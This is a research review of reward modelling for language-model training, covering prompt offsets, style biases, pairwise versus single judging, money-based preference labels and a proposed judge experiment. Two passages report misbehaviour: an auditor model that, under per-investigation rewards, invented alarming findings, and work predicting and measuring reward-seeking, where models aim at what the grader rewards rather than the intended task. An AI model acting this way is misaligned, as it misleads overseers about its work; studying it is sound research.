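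The prompt-free part is not always shallow. Arithmetic errors, for example, make an answer worse under almost any prompt. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that when the prompts related to an answer vary little, its prompt-free reward can be close to its total reward. For example, a detailed summary of a particular news article almost certainly came from a request to summarise that article. If only one prompt is possible, the calculation assigns the entire gap to the prompt-free part, including everything the reward model learned about accuracy and coverage. The split is most informative for answers that could plausibly reply to several requests.

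Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training comparisons. At each step, they train the reward model on pairs whose two responses have similar prompt-free rewards, and return the other pairs to the pool for later. In their tests, this improved both the reward model's performance on new material and the language models trained with it.

### Following the style that a prompt asks for

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models' style preferences adapt to the prompt. They had AI models write four answers to each of 1,097 requests, varying how formal, concise, technical, objective and well structured the answers were. They then had AI models write four new prompts for each set of answers, so that each answer was the best fit for one prompt. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt was a request for a precise legal definition, which suited a short, formal answer.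 Another was a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suited a long, casual one.

The baseline for this design is a reward model that ignores the prompt. It would rank the four answers the same way every time, so it would choose the right one for exactly one prompt in four. If it gave no ties, it would also get exactly half of the pairs right.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen correctly |
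|---|---|---|
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |

The best of the 24 reward models chose the right answer from four options 49.3 per cent of the time. On pairs, the top score was 70 per cent, while a model that ignored the prompt would score 50 per cent. Lamparth and colleagues used the second model in the table for their length-penalty experiment.

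A reward model that guessed at random would also score 50 and 25 per cent, so these figures alone don't show a fixed preference for certain styles. Mao and colleagues' result is better evidence of one, since random guessing would not have produced the same gaps when the prompts changed. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, because AI models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, though Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the material by hand.

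A language model trained by direct preference optimization has the lowest score in the table. Its rating of an answer depends on how much more likely training has made that exact text. In *RMGAP*, reward models with a separate scoring component did better than language models trained this way from the same base model.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain a similar difference. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same data and objective. They tested them on paraphrased and translated answers, and on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The kind with a separate scoring component did better on the paraphrased and translated answers, but the other kind did as well or better on the new subjects.

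They attribute this to superficial cues in the wording. When a model's score for an answer depends on the probability of its text, raising one answer's score may not raise the score of another answer with the same meaning, and can even lower it. Bansal and colleagues' method for training on cross-prompt comparisons scores answers this way. A bias found with their method might therefore be weaker in a reward model that has a scoring component, even if both are trained on the same comparisons.

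### Judging answers in pairs or singly

AI judges supply many of the comparisons that developers use, so it matters whether these judges rely more on superficial features when comparing two answers than when scoring each one alone. Nowlis and Simonson found that shoppers gave more weight to easily compared attributes, such as price, when they chose between products directly. Some experiments suggest that direct comparison makes AI judges rely more on superficial features, while others suggest the opposite.

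He et al. found that language models did better after training on scores an AI judge gave to one answer at a time than after training on scores it gave to two answers together.

Zhou and Li found the opposite with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. It ranked 58.2 per cent of pairs correctly when it saw the answers together, but only 43.8 per cent when it scored them one at a time. The second figure is below the 50 per cent that a judge would get by ignoring the prompt. This is probably due more to coarse scores than to poor judgement, because Zhou and Li count ties as errors, and a judge that gives whole-number scores will often give two answers the same score. A method that turns the same model's word probabilities into a score, and so produces few ties, reached 66.8 per cent.

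Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches as training signals. They trained a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find hidden behaviours that they had planted in other models. When they rewarded each investigation on its own, the model learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on a judge's comparison of two investigations were harder to exploit, but the researchers still had to include models without planted behaviours in the training to keep false alarms rare.

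The two investigations in each pair covered the same model in the same scenario, so they correspond to same-prompt comparisons. The judge could check one investigation against the other, as a reader can with two summaries of one article. This would help less if the investigations covered different models with different secrets.

None of these three experiments measured how much weight the judge gave to length or fluency in each format. They compared overall results, which also depend on ties, the wording of the instructions and what the judge had to assess.

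### How a bias in the reward reaches the trained model

A language model's behaviour shifts towards whatever goes with a high score. By the formula for the best trained model, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). If length and score follow a joint normal distribution among the answers to a prompt, this changes their average length by

covariance of length and score / β

Suppose that answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 50 words, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and length and score have a correlation of 0.3. The covariance is 15, so the average answer becomes 15 words longer when β is 1 and 150 words longer when β is 0.1. A modest correlation can have a large effect on length when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak.

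*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a more general version of this relationship, the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

In trait hitchhiking, a trait spreads without being the target of the reward. Suppose a reward model rewards useful detail but not length. If detailed answers are longer, training will still make the answers longer. Long answers from a trained model therefore don't prove that its reward model or the judges had a length bias. A researcher would also need to know how the reward model scores answers with the same content but different lengths.

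Other experiments also show that biases in the reward can change a language model's behaviour. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report that training often improves answers at first and then makes them worse, as the language model begins to exploit errors in the reward model. The answers then have problems such as redundant text and excessive caution. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a change to the reward shortened the answers and made them more confident.

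It is harder to predict which biases will appear in the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues' training without the length penalty did not make the language model's answers more confident, even though reward models tend to favour confident answers. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a widely used test, produced the weakest language model. A cross-task bias in a reward model would therefore give researchers reason to expect a change in the language model's answers, but they would have to train the language model to find out how large the change was.

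### Varied training and strategies that work everywhere

The variety of training tasks may also matter, even if judges keep the same criteria. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever its grader rewards instead of the task its developers intended.

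Some arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 steps, split evenly across its tasks. With ten tasks, a skill that helps in only one of them gets 1,000 steps of practice, while with 1,000 tasks it gets ten. A strategy that works in every task gets all 10,000 steps in both cases. The difference is smaller in practice because real tasks share many skills.

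*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate by the end. The rarer it is initially, the more variety this takes, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Evidence from full-sized models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in July 2026 that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run sided more with their grader's apparent preferences. The blogger vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. The two models and their training differ in many ways, and neither experiment varied how diverse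 the tasks were.

The prediction resembles Johnson's finding in that both people and models rely on something general when they face more variety, but the causes differ. Johnson's students considered two unlike products at once and needed a basis for choosing between them. A language model in training attempts one task at a time, so it never has to choose between a summary and a recipe. In the model, a general strategy spreads because training reinforces it more often.

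The general strategy also need not be shallow. Writing at length might raise the score on most tasks, but so would reading the request carefully. Which spreads faster depends on how often the language model already does each and how much reward each brings.

If the prediction holds for length, a dataset with many kinds of task could strengthen a length bias even if every comparison were between answers to the same prompt. Cross-task datasets contain many kinds of task by design. If a model trained on one gave longer answers than a model trained on same-prompt comparisons of summaries, a researcher could not tell whether the cause was the judges' choices between unlike texts or the wider range of tasks.

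## Putting answers to different prompts on one scale with ratings or money

To compare answers to different prompts, a developer can ask judges to rate each answer on a fixed scale, or to state how much they would pay to swap one answer to a prompt for a better one. Neither method requires judges to choose between unlike texts, such as a summary and a recipe. Under the hypothesis, judges would change their criteria when making such choices. But a scale helps only if a number on it means the same thing for every task.

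### Selecting from a mixed pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether ratings help a developer select from a pool of answers to different prompts. The developer keeps the 30 per cent of answers with the highest scores. They judged the selection by the average human rating of the answers kept. Their main pool came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which one person rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. The pool had 378 prompts with four answers each, so the developer would keep 454 of the 1,512 answers.

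Picking answers at random gives an average rating of 2.83, and picking them by the human ratings gives 3.73. Picking them with any of the study's six main reward models gives between 3.20 and 3.33.

To find out whether ratings can improve the offsets, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to predict them. The average squared error on the answers to one prompt splits into two parts:

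error = error in the gaps between answers + (average score − average rating)²

If two recipes written for the same prompt have ratings of 4 and 2, and the model scores them 3 and 1, the model has the gap between them right but their average one point too low. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt give information only about the gap, so they can't reveal the error in the average.

The researchers trained three versions of each model. One used the correct average rating for every prompt, another used averages shuffled between prompts, and the third left out the second part of the error. All three started from the same model and used the same answers and number of training steps. They trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, repeated each run five times and tested the results on 1,123 new prompts.

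| Prompt averages used in training | Mean rating of selected answers, 1.7 billion parameters | Same-prompt pairs ranked correctly | Mean rating of selected answers, 0.6 billion parameters | Same-prompt pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At the larger size, the model trained with correct averages selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than the model trained without them (interval 0.072 to 0.160). Random selection scored 2.850 on these prompts and perfect selection scored 3.808. The model trained with correct averages covered 52 per cent of that gap, and the model trained without them covered 39 per cent. Shuffled averages were no better than none at this size, so the gain came from the information in the averages and not from the extra training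 term.

The model without averages was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, so a developer who picked a reward model by the usual same-prompt benchmarks would have picked the one that was worse at comparing answers to different prompts.

In another experiment, the researchers trained on pairs from a later dataset, HelpSteer2, and included a Bradley-Terry model for comparison. The larger model trained with correct averages selected answers rated 0.180 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's. The version trained without averages selected answers rated 0.120 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's, so only about a third of the advantage came from knowing the averages, and the rest from other differences between the two kinds of training.

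### Removing the averages from finished reward models

If the offsets of existing reward models are arbitrary, removing them should do little harm. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write 12 extra answers to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of those answers from every candidate's score. This changes the offset but not the ranking within each prompt.

The selected answers became less helpful for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the worst case, the subtraction replaced half of the selected answers. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced.

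Three of the six reward models were trained on pairwise preferences, and these three lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Their offsets must have contained useful information even though the training objective did not require it. This fits Hasanaliyev and colleagues' suggestion that reward models learn a single scale because it helps them generalise. It also somewhat weakens the case for cross-prompt comparisons, because these models already contain part of the information that such comparisons would supply.

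The six models could still have gained between 0.36 and 0.48 points if places had been divided between prompts in the best possible way, without changing any ranking within a prompt. Fixing those rankings as well would have added only about 0.05 more. Some of this potential gain is unattainable because the calculation treats each person's single rating as the truth, including any mistakes.

The raters' habits can't explain the whole result. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. On this test, removing the averages lowered the share of selected answers that complied by 6 to 11 percentage points, again for all six models. On summaries of news articles, five of the six models selected worse answers and one hardly changed.

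Nobody has yet shown that better selection leads to a better language model. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on answers selected with and without the averages and found no difference. The test was weak because its two AI judges often changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. At best, they gave the same verdict in both orders for 27 per cent of the prompts.

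### Why scores cluster by prompt

The same study measured how much of the variation in scores is between prompts. If two answers to one prompt score 1 and 2 and two answers to another score 5 and 6, most of the variation is between prompts. On HelpSteer2, 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the six reward models' scores was between prompts, compared with about zero for people's helpfulness ratings of the same answers.

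The contrast is smaller on the original HelpSteer data. The figure was between 45 and 65 per cent for 18 reward models and AI judges, and 26 per cent for people. Random error in the ratings lowers the human figure. Correcting for it raises the figure to between 32 and 55 per cent, depending on how reliable a single rater is. The reward models may therefore exaggerate differences between prompts only a little on that dataset.

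Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Much of the clustering remained, and 44 to 59 per cent of the variation on HelpSteer2 still lay between the original prompts. The reward models no longer had those prompts, so the remaining clustering must have come from the answers. Two answers about tax law share a subject, a vocabulary and often a level of difficulty, and any of these can affect a reward model's score.

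The original offsets didn't necessarily come from the answers alone. For the reward model Tulu-3-8B-RM, the prompts' average scores with the fixed instruction had a correlation of 0.81 with their average scores with the real prompts. For one of the Skywork models, the correlation was only 0.13, so the fixed instruction produced a largely different set of clusters. The part of the offset that tracks human ratings seems to depend on the prompt. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

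Answer length might explain the clustering, since some prompts call for longer answers. The researchers adjusted the HelpSteer2 scores for the logarithm of each answer's length. The share of variation between prompts fell most for a model called ArmoRM, from 51 to 46 per cent, and did not change for another model.

Those small changes slightly understate the role of length, because the adjustment also removed variation within prompts. Length accounted for 33 per cent of the between-prompt variation in ArmoRM but only 4 per cent in one of the Skywork models. On the original HelpSteer data, it accounted for almost none in any of the six models. So length explains some of the clustering in some reward models, but not most of it in any of them. This statistical adjustment can't show how a score would change if someone padded an answer.

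Complexity does not appear to explain much of the clustering, although 64 per cent of the variation in people's complexity ratings of the HelpSteer2 answers lay between prompts. Adjusting the reward models' scores for people's ratings of complexity and verbosity changed the between-prompt share by no more than two percentage points. The cause of most of the clustering is unknown.

Prompt length is associated with a clearer bias. Among HelpSteer2 prompts with a single user message, all 17 reward models and AI judges tested gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. People rated the answers to both halves almost equally helpful. A developer who used these scores to select answers from a pool of short and long prompts would probably keep too few answers to the long ones.

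### Ratings taken from ordinary conversations

Developers can also get ratings without hiring raters. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used an AI model to infer how satisfied users were with each answer from what they wrote next. They dropped the unclear cases, which left about 186,000 answers labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

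WildReward learns three probabilities for each answer, that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7, which is the average label these probabilities imply. The user who gave the feedback was thinking about only one task.

To test whether the scores were comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues took 948 answers that users had received well or badly. They measured how often a randomly chosen good answer scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one, whatever the prompts. WildReward did much better than reward models trained on pairs of answers, but it had an advantage because the test answers came from the same collection as its training data and the researchers labelled them in nearly the same way.

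That advantage disappeared on HelpSteer, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the answers WildReward selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main reward models. WildReward's scores may still compare satisfaction across prompts, because user satisfaction and rated helpfulness may be different things.

Some evidence suggests that feedback of this kind is less influenced by shallow features. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and its hard level is designed to expose models that rely on style and length. The larger version of WildReward ranked 69.7 per cent of the hard pairs correctly, compared with 62.8 per cent for the best of eight other reward models. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. A paid judge who never tries to use the answer is less likely to notice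 the error.

But shallow features could still affect the AI model's estimates of user satisfaction. When the user's message was unclear, the model's instructions allowed it to judge the answer directly, and they listed being "structured" as one sign of high quality.

Users' feedback can also be biased against a whole type of answer, and a few biased labels can have a large effect when they all concern one kind of task. People often reacted badly when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request. The researchers corrected 572 labels that came from these reactions, about 0.3 per cent of the data. The smaller version of WildReward scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4 per cent of test cases with this correction, and in 28.5 per cent without it.

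### What same-prompt choices leave out besides the offset

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) addresses another gap in same-prompt data, which is that a judge's choice shows which answer is better but not by how much. This matters because training often has to trade an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO). The loss on 27 of them was higher at the end than at the start, even though the total loss fell.

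No algorithm can always make trade-offs between prompts correctly if it learns only from choices between answers to the same prompt. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better medical answer, and model B gives the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other cares more about the poem. Their choices are identical, so any such algorithm must recommend the same model to both, and it will be wrong for one of them however much data they collect.

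The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap between two answers from how often judges prefer one of them. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency shows how easily people can tell which answer is better, not how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, or medical advice without a dangerous error, so the formula would give both improvements about the same value. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

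Their solution is to ask for an amount of money. A labeller sees two answers to one prompt and states the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to make the difference between its scores match the payment, by minimising

(score of better answer − score of worse answer − payment)²

Asking labellers how much they would pay for the answer they prefer could reduce a length bias. Suppose the longer answer wins eight of ten comparisons because it is slightly fuller, and each time the labeller would pay 10 cents for it. In the other two, the longer answer contains a dangerous error, and the labeller would pay $5 for the shorter one. A Bradley-Terry model whose only input is which answer is longer would give the longer one a bonus of 1.39. A model with the same input, trained on the payments, would learn the average payment for the longer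 answer, minus 92 cents. The payments would make the bias worse if labellers were willing to pay a lot for length itself.

Payments don't determine the prompt offsets, because every payment concerns two answers to the same prompt. A theorem in the paper confirms this. If someone pays $5 to improve a recipe and $1 to improve a summary, we learn which improvement is worth more to them, but not whether the better recipe is worth more than the better summary. A developer can use the payments to train a language model, but not to decide which answers to keep from a pool of answers to different prompts.

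A developer could extend the method by asking how much a labeller would pay to get each answer rather than no answer. If having no answer counted as zero for every prompt, this would fix the offsets too. Whitfill and Slocum did not try this.

### What the payments added

Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers state amounts of money for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and released the data as CardinalPrefs. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The labellers reported that stating an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing an answer.

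To check that the amounts were meaningful, the researchers trained one model on the payments, using a method they call cardinal DPO (CDPO), and another on the choices alone, using ordinary DPO. They then compared each model's score gaps with new payments. The model trained on payments had a 55.92 per cent lower squared error.

Some of that improvement could come from the units. A model trained to predict payments learns how large they usually are, so it makes smaller errors even if it can't distinguish important improvements from trivial ones. The researchers gave the payments the same overall spread as Bradley-Terry scores, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. A fairer test would have rescaled the other model's gaps to fit the payments before comparing the errors.

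Their first training experiment tested more directly whether payments for different prompts can be added up. Labellers stated payments for three prompts, then chose between two imaginary language models that differed only on those prompts. CDPO's preferred model matched the labeller's choice in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO's in 83.3 per cent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO matched the labeller's choice 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent. This is good evidence that the amounts reflected real trade-offs, although the researchers had piloted several versions and expanded one that looked promising.

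The second experiment used a reward model in place of people, and CDPO achieved a 50 per cent higher average reward than DPO. CDPO learned from the exact size of every gap, without the noise in human estimates, so the result shows what perfectly accurate payments could add.

In the third, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on the real payments:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer ranked higher, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
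| The same, with pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, pairs that differed mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, pairs that differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified each pair as differing mainly in substance or in style, including clarity, tone, formatting and conciseness. The model trained on payments matched people's preferences about style less often and their preferences about substance slightly more often. One would expect this if people pay little for style and a lot for correct content.

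The evidence is thin, however. Guessing would rank 50 per cent of the pairs correctly, so neither model had learned much, and both did worse than guessing on substance. The results also depended heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table uses a β of 0.1. With a β of 0.01, DPO ranked 50 per cent of all pairs correctly and CDPO 65 per cent, while with 0.25 both ranked only 34 per cent correctly. Differences of two or three points are hard to interpret when changing β shifts the results this much.

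Whitfill and Slocum did not report how long the trained models' answers were or how much weight either method gave to length. Their closest result is the difference on style, which covers formatting and tone as well as conciseness.

### When a rating is relative to the task

Ratings of AI answers can have the problem that Johnson illustrated with Budweiser and Coke. If a rater gives a recipe 4 out of 4 because it is excellent for a recipe, and a summary 2 because it is mediocre for a summary, the ratings don't show which text is more useful.

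If raters graded every task this way, summaries and recipes would get about the same average rating. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn offsets that give the average summary and the average recipe about the same score. Some developers may want that, since it would keep a selection of answers made by score balanced across tasks. But the similar averages would result from how people grade, so they wouldn't measure how the tasks compare.

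Raters for HelpSteer2 scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, and may have rated each relative to the other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the two helpfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.08, so a high rating for one answer did not predict a high rating for the other. In HelpSteer, where people rated the answers independently, differences between prompts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in helpfulness. The two datasets also used different raters and different sources of answers, so the rating procedure may not explain the contrast.

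Raters grade some qualities without adjusting for the prompt. The HelpSteer2 raters, for example, consistently rated answers to some prompts as more complex than answers to others. Helpfulness is harder to compare across tasks than complexity, perhaps because it depends more on what the user asked for, but it is more useful to train on.

Longer answers also get higher ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the language model, the answer's position and 11 other features. Among pairs of answers from the same language model, the difference was 1.84 points. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and some of those answers probably were.

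The participants rated up to four answers to each prompt, so they could compare the answers. Nowlis and Simonson's results suggest that people would give less weight to length if they saw each answer alone, but these data can't show whether this is true.

The weight on length also varied. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics and rose with the length of the prompt. Raters can therefore change their criteria between kinds of request, even when nobody asks them to compare across requests. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings might apply the heavier weight to requests where people care less about length.

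### When nobody has to pay

Money has a more consistent unit than ratings, since $5 is five times $1 for both a recipe and a summary. The labellers in CardinalPrefs never paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. Overstating every amount by half would make no difference, because the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. It would matter if labellers overstated some kinds of improvement more than others. For example, they might name large sums for medical answers because that feels responsible.

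That division could also remove real differences. Each pair in the training data had one labeller. If one of the five got mostly important prompts, dividing by the standard deviation would shrink that labeller's payments to match everyone else's. The researchers also combined two ways of asking. Some labellers gave amounts of money, while others valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. On a small separate set of pairs, the labellers agreed with each other about 67 per cent of the time.

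A comparison with a large payment isn't always informative. The researchers picked one high-payment example at random, and the worse answer in it was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. Any real answer is worth much more than an error message, but a language model learns little about quality from that comparison.

A more basic objection applies to both ratings and money. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that judges' responses often don't express any real preference, and that researchers should check whether a person's attitude is consistent before treating it as data. If a judge has no preference, asking for a number doesn't create one and can make a guess look precise.

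How strongly people say they prefer an answer carries some information. In the repeat judgements for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people's "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested reward models only on the "much better" ones. Payments may measure such weak preferences better than choices do. If a labeller would pay 10 cents more for one answer today and 10 cents more for the other tomorrow, their choice reverses even though the difference in value they put on the answers shifts by only 20 cents.

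## An experiment that would test the hypothesis

The design proposed below would test whether a criterion shift in judges' choices carries over into a model trained on those choices. Nobody has run it, and the effect sizes in its calculations are assumptions. It starts with a reanalysis of existing data, continues with an experiment on human and AI judges, and ends by training reward models on the different kinds of choice.

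### Reanalysing existing comparisons

Bansal and colleagues have published their data, so a team could look for a length effect there before collecting new data. The table shows how often ChatGPT chose the same answer in both orders.

| | Pairs in each format | Consistent choices, same prompt | Consistent choices, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 11,800 | 7,200 (61%) | 7,700 (65%) |
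| Dialogue | 12,800 | 9,400 (73%) | 8,500 (66%) |

With different prompts, ChatGPT became slightly more consistent on summaries and less consistent on dialogue, whereas agreement among the human judges dropped mainly on summaries. Noise in AI labels may therefore be a poor guide to noise in human labels.

The team would need a separate quality score for each answer. A current AI model could supply these scores by checking the answers one at a time for accuracy. The team could then estimate how much length and quality each affected the choices. Using pairs with similar length differences, it could also test whether length mattered more relative to quality when the prompts differed.

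Each prompt in the data has two answers, and the team could use their average length as a rough estimate of the typical length for that prompt. This would let them separate a preference for prompts that draw long answers, which prompt offsets can absorb, from a preference for answers that are long for their prompt.

ChatGPT made enough choices on summaries for the analysis to detect a small effect. The analysis estimates how much one standard deviation of extra length raises an answer's chance of winning. If that amount differed between the formats by about 2.3 percentage points, the analysis would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The human data contain about 500 choices per group if the groups are equal in size, so the difference would have to be about nine points for the same chance of detection.

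Finding no effect would leave the question open, because Bansal and colleagues gave every judge general criteria and never paired a summary with a dialogue answer. A clear effect even under those conditions would be a good reason to run the full experiment.

### Writing the answers and pairing them

The human stage needs answers whose correctness, length and fluency vary independently. The team could choose four tasks with checkable answers, such as summaries, recipes, short programs and travel directions. For each prompt, it would write 18 versions of one answer, one for each combination of three levels of correctness (no error, a minor error or a serious one), three lengths (80, 160 or 320 words) and two levels of fluency.

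Editors would lengthen an answer by restating its content rather than adding detail, because new detail could make the answer better. They would add an error by changing a fact, and reduce fluency by making the sentences clumsy without changing their meaning. Other readers would check that each edit changed only what it was supposed to. Judges might dislike the padding, and the experiment would then test whether they dislike it less when the prompts are less alike.

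The same answers would then appear in pairs at four levels of comparability:

| Level | Prompt for answer A | Prompt for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | Summarise this article about a flood | Summarise this article about a flood |
| Reworded prompt | Summarise this article about a flood | Give me the main points of this article about a flood |
| Same task, another topic | Summarise this article about a flood | Summarise this article about an election |
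| Different task | Summarise this article about a flood | Give me a recipe for lentil soup |

Judges would always see two prompts on the screen, even when the prompts were identical. If length counted for more even when the prompts were only reworded, the layout would be a more likely cause than any real difference between the tasks. Zhou and Li produced such rewordings for their benchmark by having AI models write two paraphrases of each prompt and keeping those that were close in meaning.

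Judges may also like summaries more than recipes, or the reverse, whatever their quality. To remove the effect of this preference, the team would show each unlike pair in two forms, one with a correct summary and a faulty recipe, and one with a faulty summary and a correct recipe. Suppose that 90 per cent of judges choose the summary in the first form and 30 per cent choose it in the second. The log-odds of choosing the summary are then 2.20 and −0.85. Half their difference, 1.52, is the average weight on correctness for the two tasks, and half their sum, 0.67, is the advantage of summaries over recipes. The team would compare 1.52 with the average of the weights it found in same-prompt comparisons of summaries and of recipes.

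Each judge would work at all four levels, in randomly ordered blocks. Kivetz and Simonson found that the weight people gave a shared attribute carried over to their later choices, so the team should also analyse each judge's first block separately.

### The choice model

At each level, the team would fit

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(κ(αΔquality + λΔlength + φΔfluency))

where logistic is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. Δquality is 1 if A is correct and B has a serious error, Δlength is the number of times B's length must double to match A's, and Δfluency is 1 if only A is fluent. The weights α, λ and φ describe what judges care about. The precision κ describes how reliably they act on it, and a lower κ moves every choice towards 50–50. When the prompts differ, the model also needs an offset for each prompt.

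κ and the weights cannot be estimated separately from choices alone, because doubling κ and halving every weight gives the same predictions. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that most models of this kind set the scale of the error to 1. This is harmless within one set of choices but misleading when comparing two sets, because the amount of error can change with task complexity. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* stresses that such a change does not reflect a difference in preferences.

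The ratios λ/α and φ/α avoid the problem because κ cancels out of them, and only a change in these ratios counts as a criterion shift. If λ/α is 0.31, for example, doubling an answer's length is worth 31 per cent as much as avoiding a serious error, however careless the judge is.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, used a two-step test that suits this problem. They asked people in Beijing to choose between ways of travelling, such as a private car or a taxi, and presented the options in several formats. They first tested whether the weights were the same in every format while letting the amount of noise differ. If the weights passed that test, they would then test whether the noise was the same too. The format made no statistically significant difference to the weights.

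With three weights and four levels, a model with separate weights at every level has 12 parameters besides the prompt offsets. A model with the same weight ratios at every level but a different κ at each has six. If the ratios are constant, twice the difference in the two models' log-likelihoods follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. If that test finds no shift in the ratios, a similar test with three degrees of freedom shows whether κ changed.

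### How noise can look like a preference for length

Suppose that judges comparing answers to the same prompt choose a long answer with a serious error over a short correct one 25 per cent of the time, and that they do so 37 per cent of the time when the answers are to different tasks. Noise alone could cause this increase, without any stronger preference for length. The log-odds of 25 per cent are −1.10. If noise halves κ, the log-odds halve to −0.55, which corresponds to 37 per cent.

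Other pairs can distinguish between the explanations. In the table, α starts at 1.6 and λ at 0.5, long answers are twice as long as short ones, and all the answers are equally fluent. Each of the last three columns shows the effect of changing one number by enough to produce the same 37 per cent.

| How often judges choose the first answer | At the start | κ halves | λ rises to 1.05 | α falls to 1.05 |
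|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong, against short and right | 25% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Long, against short, equally correct | 62% | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Right, against wrong, equally long | 83% | 69% | 83% | 74% |
| Long and right, against short and wrong | 89% | 74% | 93% | 82% |
| λ/α | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Pairs that differ only in length are especially useful because more noise makes judges choose the longer answer less often, while a stronger preference for length makes them choose it more often. But the two changes can occur together and cancel out. If κ halved and λ doubled, judges would still choose the longer answer 62 per cent of the time. The team therefore also needs the pairs that differ only in correctness to calculate the ratio.

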